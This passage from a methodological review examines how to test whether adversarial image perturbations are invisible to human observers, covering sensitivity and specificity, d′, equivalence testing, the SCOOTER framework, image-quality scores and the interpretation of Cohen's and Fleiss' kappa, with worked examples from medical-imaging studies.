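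Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers. They showed ten of the images to two groups of 100 people, who each chose from four labels. When the three wrong labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted the image's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network classified an image containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to guess when the other options are unrelated objects, but much harder when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". In another experiment, agreement fell below chance when the images were replaced with less typical ones that networks classified just as confidently.

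This criticism applies less to the paired photographs. Both versions in each pair show the same object, and reversing the question reverses the prediction, so eliminating implausible labels cannot produce the bias. However, the strength of the effect varied between categories, and the experiments covered only a few common ones, such as cats, birds and bottles. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the 2018 experiment with brief glimpses found a real effect, but stress that it lowered people's accuracy by less than ten percentage points, while networks misclassified the same images with high confidence.

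### What influence implies about detection

If choices are biased at ε = 2 while people feel that they are guessing, then failing to report a perturbation does not prove that it has no effect on vision. It is less certain that those participants could not see the perturbation, because the researchers asked them which picture was more cat-like, not whether the two pictures differed. Two versions that each stay within 2 levels of the original can differ from each other by up to 4 levels, the size at which Sen and colleagues' observers noticed FGSM noise on the panda. Settling the matter would require asking the same people both questions about the same pictures.

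An effect on choices does not prove that people can pick out perturbed images. Both pictures in each pair were perturbed, so participants had no clean image to identify, and the 52% cannot be converted into a sensitivity or a specificity. A participant could lean towards the correct picture and still call both clean. Direct evidence of detection has to come from tests such as the bird survey.

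## Sensitivity and specificity as a measure of imperceptibility

Sensitivity depends on both what observers see and how readily they answer "perturbed", so a test of imperceptibility also needs the same observers' answers to clean images. An observer who calls every image perturbed has a sensitivity of 100%, and one who never does has a sensitivity of zero, even if neither looks at the images.

If a perturbation is invisible, an observer in a yes/no task flags perturbed and clean images equally often. Sensitivity then equals the false-alarm rate, whatever that rate is, so J = 0 and d′ = 0. The two observers whom Allyn and colleagues tested on skin lesions came close to this pattern, although they flagged more than half of the perturbed images. By contrast, an observer who flags 15% of perturbed images and 2% of clean ones has a d′ of about 1.0, so the perturbation is partly visible despite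 the low detection rate.

A sensitivity of 50% has no special meaning here, because 50% is the guessing rate only when observers choose between two images. A J well below zero is also evidence against imperceptibility. Observers who call perturbed images clean more often than unperturbed ones must be responding to something in the perturbed images, perhaps a grain that makes a soft photograph look sharper.

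### Two radiologists with different criteria

The mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lesions that a neural network had inserted or removed, shows how badly sensitivity can mislead. Before the training, Reader 1 caught 29% of the altered mammograms and Reader 2 caught 51%. But Reader 1 accepted 94% of the real mammograms, and Reader 2 accepted only 65%:

Reader 1: d′ = z(0.29) + z(0.94) ≈ −0.55 + 1.55 = 1.0

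Reader 2: d′ = z(0.51) + z(0.65) ≈ 0.03 + 0.39 ≈ 0.4

Reader 1 was better at telling altered mammograms from real ones, but she caught fewer alterations because she wanted more evidence before rejecting an image. The signal detection model predicts that she would have caught about 73% of the altered mammograms if she had relaxed her criterion until she rejected 35% of the real ones, as Reader 2 did.

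The two readers rank in the same order on J, 0.23 to 0.16, but the difference is within the margin of error. The difference in d′ is clearer, about 0.6 with a margin of 0.4. But it depends on assuming two bell curves of equal width, and on the 13 or so real mammograms that Reader 1 did not accept. With 18 such errors, her d′ would have been 0.8.

### Why a non-significant result is not enough

Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible when observers' scores do not differ significantly from guessing. Fazlija and colleagues point out in their account of SCOOTER, their framework for online studies, that this does not follow, because the test may have been too small to find a difference. If people can pick the perturbed image out of two 65% of the time, a test with 20 judgements will miss this about three times in four at the usual 5% significance level. Recruiting fewer people therefore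 makes a study more likely to report that an attack is imperceptible, even when people can detect it.

An equivalence test removes that incentive because the researcher has to show that any difference is small:

1. Before collecting data, choose the largest difference that would still be negligible, for example a J between −0.10 and +0.10. With equal numbers of perturbed and clean images, the share of correct answers is (1 + J)/2, so this margin corresponds to scores between 45% and 55%.
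2. Test the hypothesis that J is −0.10 or lower, and separately the hypothesis that it is +0.10 or higher.
3. Claim equivalence only if the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for J lies entirely inside the margin.

Statisticians call the procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. A small study gives a wide confidence interval and so fails to show equivalence. Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the results, because afterward they can always choose one just wide enough to pass.

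A pass means that the effect is small, but not necessarily zero. Veerabadran and colleagues found 52% at a bound of 2 grey levels, which was reliably above guessing but well within five percentage points of 50%. Whether such an effect is negligible depends on how the result will be used.

### How many judgements a test needs

For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error for n independent judgements is

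1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

When observers score about 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends 22 percentage points either way for 20 judgements, 10 points for 100 and 5 points for 400. Four hundred judgements are enough for a reasonably precise estimate, but hardly enough for an equivalence test with a margin of five points. The 90% interval used in that test would extend 4.1 points either way, so observers would have to score between 49.1% and 50.9% to pass. Observers who were purely guessing would pass only a little more than a quarter of the time. Giving them an 80% chance of passing would require about 860 judgements.

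These figures assume that each judgement is independent of the others. Real judgements come in clusters, because some people have sharper eyes or better screens, and all their answers benefit. If each observer gives m answers and the correlation between answers from the same person is ρ, then n answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 observers, 20 images each and a correlation of 0.1, the 400 answers are worth about 138, and the margin of error grows from five points to eight. Differences in criterion do less harm if everyone judges both kinds of image, because a suspicious observer gains hits and false alarms together.

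Answers can cluster by image as well as by observer. An old snapshot with traces of compression may look perturbed to everyone, and adding more observers will not make it representative of other photographs. Sen and colleagues had 42 participants but only three photographs, so they could measure visibility fairly well in those three but much less well in photographs generally. Fazlija and colleagues use a mixed-effects model, which accounts for both kinds of clustering by estimating how much answers vary between observers and between images.

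### One able observer among many

Pooling answers can hide an observer who sees the perturbation clearly, even in a large test. In a hypothetical example, 20 observers each judge 50 perturbed and 50 clean images. Nineteen of them cannot see the perturbation and call a fifth of each set perturbed. The twentieth has the same false-alarm rate but catches 45 of the 50 perturbed images, which gives a J of 0.70. The pooled sensitivity is 23.5% and the pooled false-alarm rate is 20%, so the pooled J is only 0.035. Its 90% interval, calculated as if all the answers were independent, runs from about 0.005 to 0.065, and the perturbation passes the equivalence test.

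Before the training, the five radiologists had an average sensitivity of 46% and an average specificity of 83%, which gives a d′ of 0.85. This pooled figure also fails to describe individual readers such as Reader 4, who had a d′ of 2.1, and Reader 5, who had a d′ of 0.13.

Researchers can avoid this by publishing both rates for each observer, though some of the spread between observers will be due to luck. In the example above, the best of 20 observers who could not see the perturbation would typically have a J of about 0.15. A second test with new images would show whether a high scorer has real ability. One person who can repeatedly see a perturbation is enough to refute the claim that people cannot see it.

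### SCOOTER, step by step

SCOOTER is the most complete attempt to put these principles into practice. Fazlija and colleagues define an attack as imperceptible if people's average rating of attacked images differs from their average rating of real ones by no more than a tolerance, which they set at 0.2 on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). A study has five stages:

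1. *Recruitment.* The researchers recruit people through Prolific who speak fluent English, report no colour blindness and use a desktop or laptop computer. The suggested pay is £9 an hour for about 18 minutes.
2. *Colour vision.* Participants identify digits hidden in coloured dots and must get all five test images right, because many of the attacks change colours.
3. *Comprehension.* Participants must pass a short test in spotting modified pictures. The researchers edited these pictures by hand in a photo editor, so that the examples would not reveal the style of any attack.
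4. *Rating.* Each participant rates 50 real and 50 attacked images, drawn at random, along with six attention checks. Three of the checks are badly corrupted photographs, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers discard anyone who fails two or more.
5. *Analysis.* The researchers fit a mixed-effects model and run the two one-sided tests with a margin of ±0.2.

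For the first attack, the researchers invited 128 workers. Of these, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 dropped out or had technical problems, leaving 74. Some of those who failed the colour test had probably not paid attention, since many missed the option for "no digit". The remaining workers are more careful than the general public and have shown that they can spot an edited photograph, which makes the test a strict one for the attacker.

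Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, three that recolour a photograph and three that use an image generator:

| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Recolouring | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolouring | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Image generator | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
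| AdvPP | Image generator | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Image generator | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. Gaps this large leave no doubt that the differences are real, although a failed equivalence test alone would not prove it. All six attacks are unrestricted, so the ratings are not evidence about faint noise. The attacks also targeted a classifier trained to resist attack, which may have forced them to make bigger changes than usual.

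The margin is the weakest part of the framework. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each of the first three attacks and measured how much the average rating of the real images varied. For SemAdv it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, and they chose a margin of ±0.2. This method measures how much an average varies with the choice of raters, not how large a difference matters. The groups of 50 also overlap heavily because they were drawn from the same 61 to 74 people, so their averages vary less than those of independent groups would. For the first three attacks, the researchers derived the margin from the same data they then tested with it, so it was fixed in advance only for the last three.

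Ratings of the real images also depended on what else was in the set. They averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four experiments but dropped to 0.59 and 0.72 when the attacked images came from AdvPP and ACA. Participants in those two experiments took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. They apparently found the attacked images harder to recognise and became suspicious of all the images. This effect would not have been visible if the attacked images had been compared with a fixed standard instead of with real images rated by the same people.

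### Ratings or yes/no answers

Fazlija and colleagues reasonably prefer ratings because they distinguish mild suspicion that an image was modified from certainty. A yes/no test gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, at whatever criterion the observer adopts. Five-point ratings give four pairs, because researchers can count only "definitely modified" as a detection, then add "probably modified", and so on along the scale.

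The main SCOOTER analysis instead averages the ratings, which can hide very different answers. A mean of zero could come from people who were unsure about every image, or from people who were certain that half the images were modified and the other half were real. The margin has the same problem. A gap of 0.2 could arise if one rating in five dropped by a single step, or if one image in twenty went from "definitely real" to "definitely modified" and nobody noticed anything in the other nineteen. An attack that was obvious in slightly fewer than one image in twenty could therefore pass, given enough ratings.

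A scale with "unsure" in the middle also loses the slight preferences that a forced choice records, so a choice between two images remains the more sensitive test for noise near the threshold. For more visible noise, ratings are worth collecting if researchers publish the number of answers in each category. Readers can then convert those counts into yes/no results, which can't be converted back. Fazlija and colleagues have released all 34,600 of their ratings.

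### Image-quality scores in place of observers

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so many researchers instead calculate a score from the clean and attacked images. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* (Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues, 2025) relied on two such scores. The researchers used brain scans of a person looking at clean photographs to make an image-recognition system more resistant to attack. They assumed that attacked photographs would have produced the same brain activity, arguing that the perturbations were too small to see.

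The first score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares the typical size of the change with the full range of the image. For 8-bit images it is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMS)

where RMS is the root-mean-square change in grey levels. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher score means a smaller change. The second, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images:

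SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the window in each image, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, σ₁₂ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable in dark or flat areas. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

Nakajima and colleagues state that people cannot perceive a change if PSNR is above 40 dB and SSIM is above 0.985, but they report no test with observers. At an L∞ bound of 2/255, their four attacks had average PSNRs between 43.3 and 44.6 dB and average SSIMs between 0.985 and 0.989.

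The bound on the attack guaranteed the PSNR result. If no value changes by more than 2 grey levels, the RMS change cannot exceed 2, and PSNR cannot fall below 42.1 dB. Any attack at that bound therefore passes the 40 dB cut-off, whatever pattern it adds. For images of a given size, PSNR is the L2 distance on another scale, so it has the same failings as pixel norms. Sen and colleagues' median thresholds for the macaw photograph convert to about 42 dB for PGD noise and 29.5 dB for a change in contrast, so the cut-off is too lenient for the noise and far too strict for the contrast change.

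SSIM accounts for texture. Random noise with an RMS of 1.5 levels gives a score of about 0.96 in a perfectly flat patch and 0.999 in a patch whose values have a standard deviation of 30. But averaging over the whole image can hide the low scores in flat patches. If a quarter of the photograph is empty sky, the image still scores 0.99, above the cut-off of 0.985. One of the four attacks averaged exactly 0.985, so unless its images all had nearly the same score, a good number of them must have been below the cut-off.

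The cut-offs come from research on image compression, and they seem to have changed meaning along the way. Nakajima and colleagues credit an earlier study, most likely a 2013 workshop paper by Ponomarenko, Zemliachenko, Lukin and two others. Zemliachenko and Lukin also worked on a tool for compressing greyscale images, described in *Automated Software Tool for Compressing Optical Images with Required Output Quality* (Krivenko, Zemliachenko and colleagues, 2024). That paper gives the same two numbers as the approximate limit of visibility, but for different scores. The 40 dB is for PSNR-HVS-M, a version of PSNR that gives less weight to changes people are poor at detecting, and the 0.985 is for MSSIM, a version of SSIM that compares the images at several scales.

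PSNR-HVS-M and ordinary PSNR can give very different scores for the same image. In *JPEG and BPG visually lossless image compression via KonJND-1k database*, Bondžulić, Stojanović and colleagues (2024) describe a photograph compressed until the loss was just noticeable. It scored 41.7 dB on PSNR-HVS-M but only 30.1 dB on ordinary PSNR. They analysed 503 people's judgements of 1,008 photographs, half compressed as JPEG and half as BPG, a newer format. The original and the compressed version alternated eight times a second, and the observer moved a slider to the weakest compression that still produced a visible flicker. Alternating the images makes differences easier to see than showing them side by side.

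The PSNR threshold at which people noticed compression loss varied across photographs from 23.3 to 43.0 dB for JPEG and from 28.6 to 43.7 dB for BPG. Even on PSNR-HVS-M, the threshold ranged from 34.7 to 50.3 dB. No single cut-off could fit all the photographs, although each one's PSNR threshold could be predicted quite well from how busy the original was. These thresholds are for the blocks and blur that compression leaves, and adversarial noise may be easier or harder to see at the same score.

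Nakajima and colleagues may still be right that most people would miss their perturbations, since participants in the bird survey did poorly at 2/255. But people can sometimes see changes of this size when they have the original beside them. The Carlini–Wagner images in *Hide and Seek* averaged about 42.5 dB, and students flagged them more than four times as often as they flagged identical pairs.

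More elaborate scores have not solved the problem. Fazlija and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with 15 scores that measure an image against its original. For the best of these, TOPIQ, the rank correlation with the ratings was seldom above 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks. They also combined several automated measures of image quality to rank the attacks. NCF came first, although it had the widest gap in the human ratings.

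GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can interpret images, also did the rating task, at a cost of about $5 per attack. It accepted 96% of the real images and flagged 89% to 95% of the images from four of the attacks, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. People also found AdvPP the hardest attack to detect, but they gave its images an average rating of −0.52, while GPT-4o's average was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale.

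## Why observers disagree and what a negative kappa means

Guessing gives a kappa of zero on average, so the kappa of −0.22 between Allyn and colleagues' two skin-lesion observers doesn't show that they were guessing. Observers who can see a perturbation may also have a kappa near or below zero.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa for two observers who sort the same items into categories:

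κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of images on which the observers give the same answer. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. If the first observer says "perturbed" to a share p1 of the images and the second to a share p2, then

Pe = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

A kappa of 1 means the observers agreed on every image, and a kappa of 0 means they agreed as often as they would by chance.

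An example in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* shows why raw agreement needs to be corrected for chance. A panel judged whether a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate, and pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. Two people who answered at random and used both answers equally often would agree on 50%. If each instead called a random 80% of the operations appropriate, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The pair that agreed on 60% would then have a kappa of −0.25. We can't tell whether that happened without knowing how often each panel member answered "appropriate".

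### Why moderate skill gives little agreement

Kappa depends on how well each observer detects the perturbation, and a little algebra shows how. Count "perturbed" as 1 and "clean" as 0, and let C be the covariance of the two observers' answers. C is the share of images that both call perturbed, minus the share p1p2 expected by chance. Because each observer's total number of "perturbed" answers is fixed, any excess of images that both call perturbed comes with an equal excess of images that both call clean. Observed agreement is therefore Po = Pe + 2C. Since 1 − Pe equals p1 + p2 − 2p1p2, Cohen's formula becomes

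κ = 2C / (p1 + p2 − 2p1p2)

If both observers give the same single answer to every image, the denominator is zero and kappa is undefined. Otherwise the denominator is positive, so kappa is negative exactly when C is negative.

The covariance has two parts. If π is the share of images that are perturbed, and J1 and J2 are the observers' Youden's indices, then

C = π(1 − π)J1J2 + (average covariance within the perturbed and clean images)

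The first part comes from detection. Two observers who both say "perturbed" more often to perturbed images than to clean ones will agree to some extent for that reason alone. The second part comes from how the observers react to individual pictures. It is positive if both notice noise in clear skies and miss it in foliage, or if both mistake the same grainy snapshot for a perturbed image.

In the simplest case, half the images are perturbed, each observer says "perturbed" half the time, and the observers share no cues within either kind of image. Kappa is then just J1J2:

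| Sensitivity and specificity of each observer | J of each observer | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Two observers who each classify 80% of the images correctly have a kappa of only 0.36. If one cannot see the perturbation at all, kappa is zero no matter how well the other sees it.

Kappa is also an inefficient way to find out whether people can detect perturbations at all. An observer with a J of 0.20 needs to judge about 100 images for an even chance of scoring significantly above guessing. Two such observers would need to judge about 2,400 images for the same chance of showing that their kappa of 0.04 differs from zero.

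If the mammogram readers tested by Zhou and colleagues made independent errors, the formula gives a rough estimate of their kappa before the training. The average across the ten possible pairs was about 0.09, and the highest value, for Readers 3 and 4, was about 0.27. We should therefore expect low agreement even from a panel that includes a reader who caught 71% of the altered images with few false alarms.

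### When observers share cues

Real errors are rarely independent. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares two readers on 200 chest X-rays. One reader matched the label taken from the patient's report on 86% of the X-rays and the other on 82%. In a balanced set, those scores correspond to J values of 0.72 and 0.64. If the readers' errors were independent, their kappa would be about 0.46, the product of the two J values, but it was 0.62.

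The difference comes from X-rays on which both readers contradicted the label. The readers disagreed with each other on 38 X-rays, and exactly one of them matched the label on each, so both contradicted the label on 13. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be five. Some X-rays may have been misleading, or some labels may have been wrong.

Differences in how visible the perturbation is have a similar effect. Suppose half the images contain an unmistakable cue and both observers guess on the rest. Each has a J of 0.50, so detection alone would give a kappa of 0.25, but the actual kappa is 0.50 because both observers are right on the same images. *PanoDiff-SR*, the test with real and synthetic dental X-rays, makes the converse point that kappa falls when many images carry little signal, however skilled the observers are.

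A mixture of perturbation strengths can therefore produce much of the agreement in a study. Suppose two participants in the bird survey from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* each call 20% of the clean pictures perturbed, and 20%, 35%, 55% and 85% of the pictures in equally large sets at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. These rates are invented but fit the survey's description of its results. Kappa would be about 0.25. If both participants instead flagged 49% of the pictures at every strength, the same average rate, kappa would fall to about 0.05, so most of the agreement in this example comes from both participants noticing the strong perturbations and missing the weak ones.

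### Sampling error

The most common reason for a slightly negative kappa is probably chance. If two observers each say "perturbed" half the time and their answers are unrelated, the standard error of kappa for n images is 1/√n. With 50 images it is about 0.14, so 95% of such tests will give a kappa between about −0.28 and 0.28, and nearly half will give a negative one. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 400 images.

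Luck could explain the result for the skin lesions. Allyn and colleagues did not publish the full table of answers, but their sensitivity, specificity and kappa all fit the following counts, if 30 of the 50 images were perturbed:

| | Second observer: "perturbed" | Second observer: "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| **First observer: "perturbed"** | 14 | 17 |
| **First observer: "clean"** | 13 | 6 |

The observers agree on 20 images, while chance predicts between 25 and 26. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa from −0.49 to +0.04, which includes zero. The published upper limit is −0.04, but the minus sign is very probably a misprint. If the observers' answers were unrelated, kappa would be at least as far from zero as the observed value, in either direction, in more than one test in ten.

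### An observer who does worse than chance

Kappa also tends to be negative if one observer is better than chance and the other is worse, because J1J2 is then negative. After the training, Readers 4 and 5 in the mammogram study had J values of 0.65 and −0.08. If their errors were independent, their kappa would be about −0.06. Zhou and colleagues did not report this value, which is calculated here from the readers' published rates.

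The true kappa could easily have been positive. Reader 5 may have been guessing, and the two readers' errors may not have been independent. For example, both could have noticed a badly inserted lesion. A correlation of less than 0.1 between their answers within each kind of image would have been enough to cancel the negative value.

### Opposite cues

Two observers can both be better than chance and still have a strongly negative kappa. Suppose they judge 100 perturbed and 100 clean images:

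| | Both say "perturbed" | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 perturbed images** | 25 | 35 | 35 | 5 |
| **100 clean images** | 5 | 35 | 35 | 25 |

Each observer calls 60 of the perturbed images perturbed and 60 of the clean images clean, so both have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.60. But they agree on only 60 of the 200 images. Each says "perturbed" half the time, so chance agreement is 50%, and

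κ = (0.30 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = −0.40

Detection adds 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.01 to the covariance, but the covariance within each kind of image is −0.11, so the total is negative.

Kappa could be negative if two observers had opposite ideas of what tampering looks like. One might distrust grainy pictures, while the other distrusts unnaturally smooth ones. Each would then tend to suspect the pictures that the other thought were untouched. Both could still be right slightly more often than wrong, because an attack may leave grain in some pictures and blur fine detail in others.

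In this example, the two observers are more useful together than either is alone. They are right 25 times out of 30 when both say "perturbed", and equally often when both say "clean". The kappa of −0.40 therefore does not prove that they were guessing. The skin-lesion observers did not show the same pattern. In the reconstructed table, they were right on only 11 of the 20 images they agreed on.

Frequent disagreement limits how accurate two observers can be on average. When they give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + Po)/2, where Po is the proportion of images on which they agree. If both say "perturbed" half the time, a negative kappa means they agree on fewer than half the images, so their average accuracy must be below 75%. A negative kappa is compatible with some ability to detect perturbations, but in a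 balanced test it rules out both observers being right 80% of the time.

### Very few "perturbed" answers

Faint perturbations may lead cautious observers to call almost every image clean. Suppose that two observers each flag five of 100 images, and that they flag different ones. They agree on the other 90, but chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so

κ = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

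This is the lowest value possible with those rates and also the most likely if the observers choose their five images at random, because random choices would have no overlap about 77% of the time. One image flagged by both would raise kappa to 0.16, and two would raise it to 0.37. When "perturbed" answers are this rare, the sign of kappa can depend on one image.

### Reversed coding

A negative kappa may also come from a mistake in the data file. If 1 means "perturbed" in one observer's answers and "clean" in the other's, every agreement is counted as a disagreement and vice versa. When both observers use each answer half the time, only the sign of kappa changes, so a true value of 0.36 becomes −0.36. At other rates, its size changes too. Reversing the coding for both observers doesn't change kappa.

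The error is easy to spot if the researcher calculates sensitivity and specificity for each observer. An observer who classified 80% of each kind of image correctly will appear to have classified only 20% correctly. Pooling the observers' rates can hide the error completely, because one observer's true J and the other's reversed J cancel out.

For this reason, the published figures for the skin lesions cannot quite rule out a coding error. Allyn and colleagues reported only the observers' combined sensitivity and specificity, which give a J close to zero. Two observers who were both guessing would produce that result, but so would one observer with a J of 0.48 and another with a J of −0.48. If their errors were independent, the second pair would also have a kappa of about −0.22. Nothing in the article suggests a coding error, and sampling error is a simpler explanation. Separate rates for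 each observer would have settled the question.

### More than two observers

Cohen's kappa compares two people. With a larger panel, researchers can average it over all pairs or use Fleiss' kappa, which requires the same number of answers for every image. If k of n observers call an image perturbed, the share of pairs that agree on that image is

[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Po is the average of this share over all images. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from one overall rate of "perturbed" answers, p, instead of a separate rate for each observer, so Pe = p² + (1 − p)². The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

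Fleiss' kappa uses one rate pooled across observers, so differences in their criteria count as disagreement. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, one dermatologist called 70% of the images synthetic and the other called 42% synthetic. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.173, but Fleiss' kappa for the same answers is about 0.11.

Fleiss' kappa also has a higher floor. For yes/no answers, it can be rewritten as

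κ = −1/(n − 1) + Var(k) / [n(n − 1)p(1 − p)]

where Var(k) is the variance, from image to image, of the number of observers who say "perturbed". A variance cannot be negative, so kappa cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). It reaches that limit when every image gets the same number of "perturbed" votes. The limit is −1 for two observers, −0.50 for three and −0.10 for eleven, the size of the panels in the face study by Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues. With three people and two possible answers, at least two always agree, so complete disagreement is impossible. A value of −0.08 would be unremarkable for two observers, but for eleven it would be close to the maximum possible disagreement.

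*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews many other extensions, including weighted kappa. Weighted kappa suits graded scales because it counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as smaller than one between opposite ends of the scale. *PanoDiff-SR* reports weighted kappas. Its observers could also answer that they were unsure, but one never did and another did so only six times. Kappa can be lower when observers use the middle of a scale differently, even if they have the same impression of every image.

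### Kappa at extreme rates and its alternatives

Statisticians have long criticised kappa for producing low values when observers agree on nearly everything. The two chest X-ray readers, for example, agreed 81% of the time on the original displays, with a kappa of 0.620. When a mask covered a corner of the picture, they agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.265. These figures imply that chance agreement was 50% without the mask and about 80% with it, so the readers must have favoured one answer heavily when the mask was present.

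Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993), in *Bias, prevalence and kappa*, distinguished two influences on the result. One is how common each answer is overall, and the other is how much the observers' rates differ. They proposed an adjusted kappa that removes both:

adjusted κ = 2Po − 1

This gives 0.62 for the original X-rays and 0.70 for the masked ones. But it only rescales the raw agreement, with chance agreement fixed at 50% regardless of the observers' rates.

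The statistician Kilem Gwet reviews kappa's limitations in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*. His own alternative from 2008, AC1, keeps the form of Cohen's equation but calculates chance agreement differently. If q is the average of the two observers' rates of "perturbed", then

AC1 = (Po − Pe′) / (1 − Pe′), with Pe′ = 2q(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, Pe′ is 50%, the same as Cohen's Pe when each observer uses both answers equally often. As one answer becomes rarer, Cohen's Pe rises towards 1, while Pe′ falls towards 0. For the masked X-rays, AC1 would be about 0.81 if both readers used the two answers at the same rates.

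AC1 avoids the low values but creates another problem. The two observers who flagged five images each without overlap have an AC1 of 0.89, and two people who flag 5% of images at random would score about 0.90. An AC1 of zero therefore indicates unrelated answers only when the two possible answers are equally common. This is a serious fault in a test of imperceptibility, because observers who see nothing and nearly always say "clean" would appear to agree almost perfectly.

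No single coefficient solves the problem, because when observers rarely report a perturbed image, the data contain little information about agreement on such images. It is more informative to count the images that either observer flagged and report how many both flagged, which in the example is zero out of ten.

### Agreement about synthetic images

Most reported kappas come from a different task, in which observers try to tell real images from images that a computer has generated in full. They are no guide to agreement about small perturbations, but they do show how loosely kappa is connected to accuracy:

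| Images | Observers | κ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac ultrasound | 3 engineers | −0.022 | 53.3% |
| Cardiac ultrasound | 4 clinical researchers | 0.083 | 53.3% |
| Cardiac ultrasound | 3 cardiologists | 0.355 | 63.7% |
| Melanoma | 2 dermatologists | 0.173 | 66.5% |
| Vitiligo | 9 residents | 0.24 | 63.9% |
| Vitiligo | 19 senior dermatologists | 0.29 | 40.8% |
| Vitiligo | 3 leading specialists | 1.0 | 25.0% |

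The ultrasound results come from *Generative augmentations for improved cardiac ultrasound segmentation using diffusion models* (Van De Vyver, Lenz and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw 50 pairs of images and picked the one they thought was synthetic in each. The researchers didn't tell them that both images were real in five of the pairs, and calculated accuracy from the other 45. Kappa here measures how often two people picked the same image.

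The engineers' kappa of −0.022 is an average over three pairs of engineers, and the researchers give no confidence interval for it. With 45 to 50 image pairs, its standard error would be about 0.08 if the engineers' answers were unrelated. The value is so close to zero that it can't be distinguished from it, as expected when accuracy is not significantly better than guessing.

The cardiologists' kappa of 0.355 is more surprising. In a forced choice between two images, observers with accuracy a and independent errors would have a kappa of about (2a − 1)², which is 0.075 for an accuracy of 63.7%. The cardiologists evidently looked for the same features, and some of those features misled them. If they chose the left and right images about equally often, any two of them picked the same wrong image in roughly 20% of the image pairs, compared with 13% for independent errors.

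The two dermatologists in the melanoma test judged 100 real and 100 synthetic images. One recognised 91% of the synthetic images but only 51% of the real ones, and the other recognised 54% and 70%. Their published rates and kappa imply the following table:

| | Second dermatologist: "synthetic" | Second dermatologist: "real" |
|---|---|---|
| **First dermatologist: "synthetic"** | 68 | 72 |
| **First dermatologist: "real"** | 16 | 44 |

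Much of the disagreement comes from the dermatologists' different criteria for calling an image synthetic. One called 140 images synthetic and the other only 84, so they had to disagree on at least 56, and their kappa could not have exceeded 0.47. If their errors were independent, their J values of 0.42 and 0.24 would give a kappa of about 0.09. The reported 0.173 is higher, possibly because they relied on some of the same cues, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.30, so the difference may be due to chance.

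The researchers treat the low kappa as support for the realism of the images, but the support is weak because a low kappa is normal for observers with moderate skill and different criteria. The two dermatologists gave the same answer for 112 images and were right about 89 of them (79%). This is a higher accuracy than either achieved overall, which suggests that both could detect something.

### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

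In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four photographs of faces with vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin. ChatGPT had generated one, and the other three were real. The participants did not know how many were synthetic. The three leading vitiligo specialists all called the synthetic image real, and Shapiro and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 1.0 for them (p = 0.0005).

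They describe this as agreement about the synthetic image, but kappa cannot be calculated from one image that everyone calls real, because chance agreement would be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero. The p-value does fit perfect agreement over all four images, and the residents' reported p-value also fits a calculation over four images.

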